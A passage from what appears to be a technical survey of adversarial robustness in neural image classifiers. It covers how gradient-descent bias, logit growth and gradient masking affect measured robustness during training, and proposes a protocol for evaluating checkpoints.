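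A small example shows why the number of clusters matters. With one positive cluster centred at $(1, 0)$ and one negative cluster centred at $(0, 1)$, the diagonal halfway between them is 0.71 from each centre, and no classifier can have a boundary farther from both. In a second example, each class has two clusters, with positive centres at $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ and negative centres at $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. A network with one neuron per class compares the sum of the first two coordinates with the sum of the last two. An attack of length 0.5 can change each coordinate of $(1,0,0,0)$ by a quarter to reach $(0.75, -0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, where the two sums are equal. This point is still much closer to its own centre than to any other, and a network that detected each cluster separately would still classify it correctly.

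Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated the critical attack length for both designs when the scatter within clusters is small:

| Clusters in total | One neuron per class | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The first column of lengths is $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ clusters. Averaging does no harm when each class has one cluster, but does steadily more as the classes become more varied.

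Min and Vidal conjectured that ordinary ReLU networks, started from small weights, learn the class averages. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for gradient descent on exactly orthogonal clusters, in a two-layer network where only the first layer learns. The averaging is in place after a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, and it persists for a number of steps exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$. Throughout that period, accuracy on clean data is close to 100% and robust accuracy at a budget of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is close to zero. Stopping earlier within that period would therefore not avoid the fragility on this data.

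The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, which no image dataset with ten classes comes near. But Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates, so the averaging probably doesn't need $d$ to be that large.

Li and colleagues also found a way to avoid averaging without changing the training algorithm. If each example is labeled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learns separate neurons for each cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier is robust to perturbations of size up to order $\sqrt d$. But they constructed a fragile network that fits the same labels with almost no loss, so the robustness depends on both the labels and the bias of gradient descent.

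To test this on images, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with either the ten original labels or two labels, each covering five classes. They then attacked both networks on the two-class task, using PGD under the L2 norm. The network trained on ten labels was more robust, and the same was true on MNIST. This agrees with what Sanyal and colleagues found using the detailed labels of CIFAR-100. Feature averaging may explain the result, although detailed labels could also help a deep network in other ways.

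### Changing the neuron

Min and Vidal showed that the shape of the neuron can decide which solution gradient flow prefers. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, which raises the neuron's response to a power $p$:

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, \frac{\max(0,\; w_j^\top x)^p}{\|w_j\|_2^{\,p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, each neuron's response equals the ordinary ReLU response multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. With $p = 1$, this is an ordinary ReLU network. With a larger $p$, the neuron responds more weakly to inputs that only partly align with its weights.

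This changes the earliest stage of training. When the starting weights are very small, neurons first change direction and only later grow. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it and away from the negative ones, with each centre weighted in proportion to $\cos^{p-1}$ of its angle to the neuron.

Suppose that two positive centres lie at right angles and switch on a neuron that points 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. With $p = 1$, both centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards the midpoint at 45 degrees, which is the class average. With $p = 3$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the combined pull points 18 degrees from the first centre. The neuron turns towards that centre, which makes the centre's pull even stronger. With $p = 2$, the combined pull points in the neuron's current direction,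 so the neuron doesn't turn. This is why the conjecture for pReLU starts at $p = 3$. There is also an upper limit, because when $p$ is very large, almost every response is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

The 2024 paper proved that the cluster-by-cluster classifier is robust and that neurons prefer the directions described above, but it only conjectured the full course of training. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, completed the argument for data drawn from clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. They proved that gradient flow on a two-layer pReLU network finds a classifier with the best possible L2 robustness, without any attacked examples in training. A pReLU network is homogeneous, like the ReLU networks that Vardi and Frei studied, so homogeneity and an exponential-type loss don't determine whether the trained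 network is robust.

The first tests on real images used the task of telling even MNIST digits from odd ones. Networks with a higher $p$ were more robust to an improved version of PGD under the L-infinity norm, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But these networks started from weights of ordinary size, and their neurons did not specialise in individual digits, so the theorem's explanation does not account for the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest instead that the hidden layer keeps more distinct patterns within each class.

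### Directions in which the data do not vary

Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 of 784 for MNIST. Changing an input's true class never requires moving it in the remaining directions, so a robust network should ignore them. Training can fail to produce such a network in two ways, depending on whether the data have a constant nonzero value in those directions or are exactly zero.

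Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, studied the case of constant nonzero values for a linear classifier $w^\top x + b$. Suppose that every training point has the same value $\Delta_k$ along each of several perpendicular directions of unit length. Let $\gamma$ be the largest possible L2 margin, and scale the learned classifier so that the smallest difference in score between a positive and a negative point is 2. If its bias is then $B$, its margin is at most

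$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\,1/\gamma^2 + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2\,}}.$$

Two points are enough to show the effect. Let the positive one be $(11, 1)$ and the negative one $(9, 1)$. The best boundary is the vertical line through 10, which has a margin of 1 and needs $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -10$. Gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues it minimises $\|w\|_2^2 + b^2$. This sum is 101 for the best boundary. The second coordinate also always equals 1, so its weight can supply half of the offset, and the solution with the smallest sum, 51, is $w = (1, -5)$ with $b = -5$. It also gives the points scores of 1 and −1, but its margin is only $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.196. An attacker can reach the boundary by raising the second coordinate of the positive point from 1 to 1.2.

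Longer training does not fix the poor margin in this example. If both weights and the bias start at zero, the second weight and the bias receive identical updates at every step, so they remain equal. When they are equal, a classifier that gets both points right has a margin of at most 0.196. The margin is therefore poor as soon as the classifier is accurate, and it approaches 0.196 in the limit. Subtracting the average input from both points before training would remove the problem, because the points would become $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$.

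Nar and colleagues argue that deep networks create the same conditions internally. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on two classes from CIFAR-10 and examined the features that its last layer received as input. With momentum, these features varied in only two directions. With Adam or batch normalisation, the first 20 of 84 directions held almost all the variance. But when applied to the last layer, the theorem limits the margin between features, and the earlier layers determine how far the image must change to move the features by a given amount. In their experiments, a large margin in the last layer did not ensure a large margin in the image.

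Directions in which the data are zero cause a different problem, which Melamed and colleagues analysed in two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed output layer. Every update to a hidden neuron is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, the updates do too, and the part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. These leftover weights have no effect on the data, but an attacker can use them by moving an input out of the subspace.

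If $\ell$ of the $d$ directions are empty and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are on at an input, the slope of the output in the empty directions is at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$ with high probability. This holds at any point in training and for any number of examples. By the measure above, 93% of the directions in CIFAR-10 are empty, so with half the neurons on, the slope is at least 0.48.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons may switch as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues prove that one exists if the subspace leaves at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$ empty directions. Even a network with $m = 10$ hidden neurons and $d = 3{,}072$ input coordinates would need about 3,640 empty directions, which is more than the input's total number of dimensions. Real images also lie only near a flat subspace, so training eventually adjusts the weights in the directions where the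 images vary little. The result identifies a plausible source of fragility but doesn't measure how much of it a practical network has.

Smaller starting weights and weight decay both reduce the leftover weights. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent multiplies the leftover weights by 0.99995 at each step, so they halve about every 14,000 steps. In this setting, longer training with weight decay steadily removes the vulnerability. Without weight decay, the leftover weights stay fixed while the scores on the training data keep growing, so an attacker generally has to move an input further out of the subspace to change the network's answer. This might contribute to late gains in robustness, although the scores grow only logarithmically.

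### Where training ends and how it gets there

The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe the limit of infinitely long training, and so does the margin bound of Nar and colleagues. Such a result can't establish whether robustness rises or falls on the way. For that, one has to follow the decision boundary itself. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, did so in about the smallest nonlinear network possible. It has one input number, two ReLU neurons and two training points, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1:

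$$N(x) = \max(0,\, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2 x + b_2).$$

The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. Once the average loss is below 0.5, both gradient flow and gradient descent with a small fixed step size converge to that boundary, so here the limit is as robust as possible. The boundary lies at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like $\log t$ after $t$ steps. So for almost every starting point, the shortfall from the best margin shrinks like $1/\log t$, the same rate that Soudry and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

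The margin can also get worse first. Standard initialisation sets both biases to zero, which puts the boundary at exactly 0 if the two weights have the right signs. If the weights differ in size, training then pushes the boundary away from the middle. Following the update equations from $w_1 = 2.85$ and $w_2 = -0.25$ with a step size of 0.05 gives this run:

| Steps | Average training loss | Margin |
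|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.027 | 0.79 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.85 |
| 20 million | 0.000001 | 0.92 |

The neuron with the smaller weight has the higher loss on its training point, so its bias grows faster at first and moves the boundary towards the other point. Later the two biases grow at the same pace, and the growing weights slowly bring the boundary back. The training loss falls throughout, and both points stay correctly classified. Robustness falls for the first 600 steps and then rises, so measuring only one of these periods would give a misleading picture of how training affects it.

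Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow, which is fair if the goal is to get within a few per cent of the best margin. In more than a tenth of the successful runs from standard random weights, coming within 0.01 of the best margin would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. But in the run above, the margin never fell below 79% of the best value, and most of the initial damage would be tolerable in practice. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same dynamics can arise in part of the network, but they prove nothing about larger networks.

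A learning rate that grows as the loss falls, like the one Lyu and Li used, makes linear classifiers converge faster. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network a very large step can switch a neuron off permanently, and that a faster method may not approach the same solution.

### Deeper networks

The fragility theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer, and Vardi and colleagues listed deeper networks as an open problem. Recent work has extended the half of the argument about the margin in the weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that the normalised margin increases almost steadily in a broad class of deep networks, including some with residual connections, and that the weights again approach a stationary point of a margin problem. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies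 two optimizers used for large models and defines the margin relative to a norm of the weights, which is separate from the attacker's norm.

These theorems bring the analysis closer to the networks people use, but they do not establish how far a typical input is from the boundary, because that distance also depends on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Another approach is to build a classifier directly from the cluster structure instead of relying on gradient descent to find a robust one. The internal features of a pretrained network often form approximate clusters, and Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use these features to construct classifiers with guaranteed robustness in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*.

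## Which measurements follow robustness during training

Each robust accuracy in a training curve is measured by attacking the network at that point in training. When it rises, the network may have become harder to fool, or the attack may have stopped working. Attacks can fail in long runs because the logits keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, and large logits can make an attack fail without making the network more robust.

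### How large logits disable an attack

Suppose a two-class network gives an image a logit of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the wrong one. The logit lead is 2, the correct class has a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. Multiplying all the network's logits by ten raises the lead on this image to 20 and reduces the loss to about 0.000000002, but it changes no decision at any input, so the network has the same adversarial examples as before.

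PGD usually climbs the gradient of that loss. Croce and Hein write the gradient as a sum of two parts:

$$\nabla_x\,\text{loss} = \underbrace{(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y}_{\text{lowers the correct logit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i}_{\text{raises the wrong logits}}.$$

In exact arithmetic, the multiplication would do no harm here, because both parts would shrink by the same factor and an L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each coordinate. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The correct class now has a probability of 0.999999998, which rounds to 1, so $p_y - 1$ is exactly zero and the part that lowers the correct logit disappears. The part that raises the wrong logit remains, because the 32-bit format can store 0.000000002.

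The part of the gradient that survives can point the wrong way. Suppose that raising one pixel by $a$ lowers the original correct logit by $30a$ and the original wrong logit by $10a$. If the correct logit starts 2 ahead, its lead becomes $2 - 20a$, and the answer changes once $a$ exceeds 0.1. With a budget of 0.12, an attack that has the full gradient raises the pixel and succeeds. An attack that can only try to raise the wrong logit lowers the pixel instead. At $a = -0.12$, the correct logit's lead in the scaled-up network has grown from 20 to 44, so the attack fails and the image wrongly appears robust.

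At a lead of about 87, the wrong class's probability also drops below $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, the smallest number the 32-bit format stores at full precision. Once the software rounds it to zero, the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. This is an extreme case of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the gradients an attack relies on have become uninformative.

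Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradient was zero at almost every pixel, so 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In their full evaluation, the network's robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack's four attacks together.

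### How AutoAttack avoids the problem

AutoAttack includes a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Sort the logits from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}, \dots$ The difference of logits ratio is then

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The ratio is −0.5 whether the correct logit is 5 and the next two are 3 and 1, or the three are 50, 30 and 10. It is positive only when the network answers wrongly, and it contains no probabilities that could round to 1. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

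It also includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help, querying the network's scores up to 5,000 times. The other two attacks are PGD on the cross-entropy loss and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Both PGD versions start with a step size of twice the budget and halve it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving.

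Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one network, and more than 10 points lower for 13 networks. They also compared each attack in AutoAttack with the best one on the same network. The cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack did, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59, while the targeted ratio attack never left it more than 12 points higher. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the ratio attack. On another, Square Attack was the most effective, reducing robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the ratio attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

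### A ballot reader with apparently perfect robustness

The published defences in that evaluation often included unusual components that might have caused the masking, but ordinary training can cause it too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained standard networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. On one training set, a small residual network called ResNet-20 reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out bubbles. In a PGD attack on 1,000 correctly classified images, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for every image.

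A hand calculation of the last layer for two similar marks showed that the zero gradients came from rounding. One mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a difference of about 98, and its gradient was zero. The other had a difference of about 37, which gave the wrong class a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ and kept the gradient above zero.

They then ran the improved PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the gap between the two logits. The gap is the numerator of the ratio, which they couldn't use in full because it requires a third logit. The table gives the robust accuracy of two ResNet-20 networks, one trained on clearly filled or empty bubbles and the other on a set that also contained hundreds of thousands of borderline marks.

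| L-infinity budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit gap | Borderline marks added, cross-entropy | Borderline marks added, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

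At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can set every pixel to any value and so replace a filled bubble with an empty one. A working classifier would then change its answer, so the 100% in the bottom row is impossible and proves that the attack failed. The rise from 16.8% to 64.7% would be enough to prove this on its own, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

The first network does seem to be robust at small budgets, where both attacks leave it at 100%. Gradient masking therefore makes the measurement inconclusive, but doesn't show that a network is fragile.

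An attack that raises accuracy is another warning that the robustness measurement may be wrong. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini ran the code of a defence from a leading security conference. The network's accuracy rose from 92% on clean images to 100% under the defenders' own attack, at least on the images tested. Carlini changed one character so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

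### The long-training results again

Because masking gets worse as the logits grow, it casts more doubt on late rises in robustness than on late falls. How much doubt depends on the attack:

| Study | Attack | Late trend | Could growing logits explain the trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | PGD | falls | no, they would hide it |
| Ennadir and colleagues | gradient-based attacks on graphs | falls | no, they would hide it |
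| Lyu and Li | Carlini–Wagner | rises | unlikely |
| *Prevalence of Neural Collapse* | DeepFool | rises | unlikely |
| Humayun and colleagues | PGD, with AutoAttack in a separate run | rises | possibly in part |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | AutoAttack, ten steps | rises, at tiny budgets | unlikely |
| Walker and colleagues | AutoAttack | falls | no |

The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the gap between logits, which doesn't round to zero as the network grows confident. The size of the gap still depends on the logits' scale, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme scale could in principle mask the attack's gradient too. The logits in Lyu and Li's networks did become extreme, but the ranking of their checkpoints held up under different attack settings. DeepFool divides the gap by its slope, so the scale cancels.

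The large late gains that Humayun and colleagues reported are the most open to doubt, because they were measured mainly with PGD. A better attack alone would not end the dispute, since Fahradyan and colleagues found a rise in robustness using AutoAttack, while Walker and colleagues used it and found a decline. Re-attacking the saved ResNet-18 checkpoints with a scale-free loss would show how much of the original rise was real.

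A suspicion of masking can also be wrong. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suspected that failed attacks explained the contradictory findings on whether larger networks are more robust. They trained three designs at ten widths each and attacked them with PGD, and the wider networks did better. The trend was the same under AutoAttack, and a tool that checks PGD for six known kinds of failure found none. They compared widths rather than checkpoints, but the same sequence of checks would suit a long training run.

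### What each measurement costs and bounds

Attacks are expensive, so it is tempting to track something cheaper. Most of the cheaper measurements put no useful limit on robust accuracy.

| Measurement | Cost per example | What it bounds | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | none beyond training | training error, from above | it falls as the logits grow |
| Average held-out loss | one forward pass | held-out error, from above | it rises as the network grows surer of old mistakes |
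| Clean accuracy | one forward pass | robust accuracy, from above | it stays level while robustness changes |
| Input-gradient norm | one forward and one backward pass | nothing at a fixed budget | it shrinks wherever the network is right and confident |
| Average margin | a search for the nearest change of answer | very little at a fixed budget | a few distant examples hide many close ones |
| Minimum margin | the same search, on every example | the budget below which no example fails, if exact | one odd example decides it |
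| Loss on attacked inputs | tens to hundreds of gradient steps | adversarial risk, from below | it changes with confidence when no answer changes |
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | up to about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries | true robust accuracy, from above | all four attacks fail |
| Flatness of the attacked loss | the attacked loss again for every change to the weights | nothing | it depends on the scale of weights and logits |
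| Certified radius | from about two forward passes to thousands | true robust accuracy, from below | the proof weakens while the network stays the same |

The average loss limits the error rate because when the network answers wrongly, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.69. With an average loss of 0.069, at most 10% of answers can be wrong, but this doesn't limit the error rate on attacked images.

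The two margins are exact only for simple models. For a deep network, a search such as DeepFool or FAB finds an input change that alters the answer, but a smaller change may also alter it, so the search can overestimate the margin. Local complexity, the number of linear pieces near an input, is measured without an attack, so gradient masking can't affect it, but it doesn't bound robust accuracy.

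Gupta and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constant. The upper bound, the product of the bounds for each layer, was too loose to reflect any difference between their networks. A lower estimate, from the steepest slope near each test image, followed robust accuracy for two of the three designs. But an estimate from sampled points can't guarantee anything, because the steepest slope may lie between the samples.

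### Loss on attacked inputs

The average loss under PGD might reveal a trend sooner than robust accuracy, because it uses the same attack but changes smoothly. However, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that it stops following robust accuracy once it is high. They trained many ResNet-18 networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images. When the average attacked loss was above about 2.3, which is what a random guess among ten classes would give, lowering it had little effect on the share of images the attack could break.

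The loss under attack can fall with little change in the error rate, because a network can be wrong with more or less confidence. If an attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. Raising that probability to 0.05 cuts the loss to 3.0, but another class will usually still have a higher probability. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, had roughly this effect. It clearly lowered the loss under attack, but error under AutoAttack fell only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Training with some random wrong labels also lowered the loss under attack, and cut the error to 56.2%.

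AutoAttack can't give a better estimate of the attacked loss than PGD because it stops working on an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, instead of looking for the highest loss. Stutz and colleagues therefore used PGD to measure the loss and AutoAttack to measure the error.

A more recent comparison also gives a reason to distrust the attacked loss, though not the reason its author gives. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on attacked images of clothing, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, and recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps. The two loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but the networks' robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve doesn't reliably distinguish strong robustness from weak.

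Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. The large gap in accuracy appeared at 0.2. The loss curves therefore agreed with robust accuracy at the budget where both were measured, but neither predicted the gap at the larger budget. Measuring robustness at only one budget during training could miss a change of that size.

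Smooth gradients were also a poor guide to robustness. The network trained at 0.1 had a much more consistent gradient direction on the first PGD step (an average cosine similarity of 0.758, against 0.198), but it was far less robust at the larger budget.

### Flatness of the loss in weight space

Flatness describes how little the loss changes when the weights are perturbed while the inputs stay fixed. Researchers have long associated flat minima with good accuracy on new data, and Stutz and colleagues tested whether they are also associated with robustness. They attacked test images, added random noise to each layer's weights, up to half the norm of those weights, and attacked again. They then averaged the rise in loss over ten such perturbations. Across their adversarially trained networks, this average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss under attack. When they searched for the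 most harmful small change to the weights instead of adding random noise, the correlation was 0.54.

Flatness isn't a good way to follow a training run, although the 2021 result was promising. The measure needs a new attack for every perturbation of the weights, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as the attacked loss it correlates with. It also correlates less closely with actual mistakes than with that loss. Label smoothing nearly halved the average rise in loss under these perturbations, from 1.21 to 0.65, but barely reduced the error under AutoAttack. Mish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU neuron, increased the rise to 1.56 but reduced the error by three points.

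Simpler measures of flatness use the curvature of the loss, which can change even when the network's outputs stay the same. In one test by Stutz and colleagues, rescaling the weights changed the largest curvature from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness. Their measure avoids this problem by setting the size of the noise relative to each layer.

In long runs, growing logits can also reduce curvature without improving robustness. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) points out that when a network can separate the classes completely, its weights grow without limit, its curvature goes to zero, and its confidence approaches certainty. In the two-class example above, multiplying the last layer's weights by ten reduces the curvature with respect to those weights by a factor of about 50 million. If changes are measured relative to the new weights, the curvature still falls by a factor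 of about 500,000. The multiplication makes the minimum look far flatter but leaves every adversarial example unchanged.

Other recent results also disagree on the direction. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (a method designed to find flat minima) often improved networks while making their minima sharper. It tested robustness to average perturbations, not attacks. Results also differ for training on attacked images. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* found that the largest curvature rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend, but Stutz and colleagues found that flatness worsened late in the run they followed. The two studies measured flatness differently, which may explain the disagreement.

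Walter and colleagues (2026) derived a robustness certificate from flatness. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a counterexample with three training examples. All three have the input 1, but two have the label "1" and one has the label "0", so the best a classifier can do is give "1" a probability of two thirds. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a "1" example by 0.00232, over 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

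The certificate fails because it assumes that each example's loss has zero slope at the minimum. Only the average slope must be zero there, and here the slopes of the two "1" examples cancel the slope of the "0" example. Opazo also tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, changing each image's last-layer features by a thousandth of their length. The slope term that the certificate omits was typically about ten times larger than the curvature term it keeps. Opazo's repaired certificate includes the slope but covers only changes to the features. Extending it to changes in the image requires a Lipschitz bound for the rest of the network.

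### Certified radius

A certified radius is a distance around an input within which no change can alter the network's answer. Certified radii give a lower bound on robust accuracy that failed attacks cannot inflate. Attacks give an upper bound, so the two together can confine the true value to a narrow range. For one MNIST network trained to be certifiable, at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, certification gives a lower bound of 93.32% and Croce and Hein's attacks give an upper bound of 93.96%.

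The range is rarely this narrow. Interval bound propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it usually can't prove that an ordinary deep network is robust. Training a network to make its robustness easier to prove can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained this way for a budget of 8/255 classified 35.94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.22% for one trained on attacked images.

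Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If the majority is clear, then with high probability no change to the input within a certain L2 radius can alter the result of the vote. This guarantee doesn't cover the network's own answer on a single image, so a curve of these radii during training doesn't show how robust the network itself is as its loss falls.

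### Planting examples to find weak points

Robust accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't show how vulnerable the weakest ones are. Jung and Szyller look for weak points by mislabeling some training images, called canaries. They first train a reference network on the original data and use its gradients to estimate which training images lie closest to a decision boundary. They give those images the reference network's second-ranked label and train the defended network on the altered data. Then they take the canaries that the defended network has learned to misclassify and search within the budget for a change that makes it predict the original label.

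The experiments used three methods of training on attacked images. Mądry's method trains on the attacked images directly, MART gives more weight to misclassified examples, and TRADES balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. In each case, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set served as canaries, and attacks were limited to an L-infinity distance of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered |
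|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

Jung and Szyller interpret the high recovery rates as weaknesses that robust accuracy misses, but this is doubtful. Recovery turns a planted wrong answer back into the right one, which is the opposite of what an ordinary attack does. Easy recovery means that the network has confined the mistake to a small region, which is arguably the best outcome when it has to fit a wrong label. The recovery rates also cover different sets of canaries, because the network trained with TRADES learned nearly all of them and the one trained with Mądry's method learned only two thirds.

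The audit found large differences between examples. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack recovered a canary inside its certified radius.

Jung and Szyller applied the method at the end of training, but it could be more useful during a run. Wrong labels are a suspected cause of late declines in robustness, and the positions of deliberately planted ones, called canaries, are known. Checking the canaries at each checkpoint would show when the network fits them, and attacking the correctly labelled images around them would show how far their effect on robustness extends.

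### A protocol for checkpoints

No single number is enough, but a fairly cheap routine would catch most of the errors described above.

1. **Choose the norm and at least three budgets before training.** Include one well below the usual budget and one well above it, since robustness can rise at one budget and fall at another.
2. **Save checkpoints at doubling intervals**, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, because theory predicts that late changes in the margin follow the logarithm of the number of steps. Also save the network when training error first reaches zero and when held-out loss is lowest.
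3. **Attack the same images every time**, say 1,000 from the training set and 1,000 held out, and count clean mistakes as failures. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Repeat the whole run from several random starts before trusting a small trend.
4. **Record the logit lead and the share of images with a zero gradient.** Leads above 16.6 mean that 32-bit rounding has started to remove part of the cross-entropy gradient. Repeat the attack with the logits divided by 10 and by 100; if robust accuracy drops, the earlier figure was too high.
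5. **Run a scale-free attack at every checkpoint.** Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, describe a cheap one that starts with cross-entropy and switches to the logit ratio. On a large CIFAR-10 network it left 67.44% robust accuracy after 275 seconds on one GPU. The targeted attack left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds, and cross-entropy alone left 70.28%. At those speeds, a hundred checkpoints would take under 8 hours instead of 54. They tested networks already trained for robustness, so the cheap attack needs checking on ordinary ones.
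6. **Run the full AutoAttack where the conclusion depends on it**: at the first and last checkpoints, and at the highest and lowest points of the curve.
7. **Look for impossible results.** Robust accuracy must not rise with the budget or exceed clean accuracy, and it should reach zero when the attacker can change everything. Also try the adversarial examples from each checkpoint on all the others. A change that fools the late network counts against it even if an attack on the late network's own gradients couldn't find it.
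8. **Add a certificate if the network is small enough for a useful one.** Certified accuracy at one checkpoint and attacked accuracy at another can together prove a rise or a fall, which two attacks can't.

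## Whether training on attacked inputs avoids the problem

Most of the networks described so far trained on unmodified inputs, so their objective didn't directly reward resistance to attacks. Adversarial training does, by training the network on inputs perturbed to raise its current loss. On small image datasets, adversarially trained networks still become robust and then lose much of that robustness as training continues, so averaging over clean inputs isn't the whole problem. They also show this pattern far more consistently than networks trained on clean images.

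### Still an average over training examples

Adversarial training looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta;\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The maximum in adversarial training covers every allowed change to the training images, but not changes to other images. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising adversarial risk, which averages the worst-case loss over the whole data distribution. In practice, training averages that loss over $n$ stored examples, and the network can lower this average by memorising them individually.

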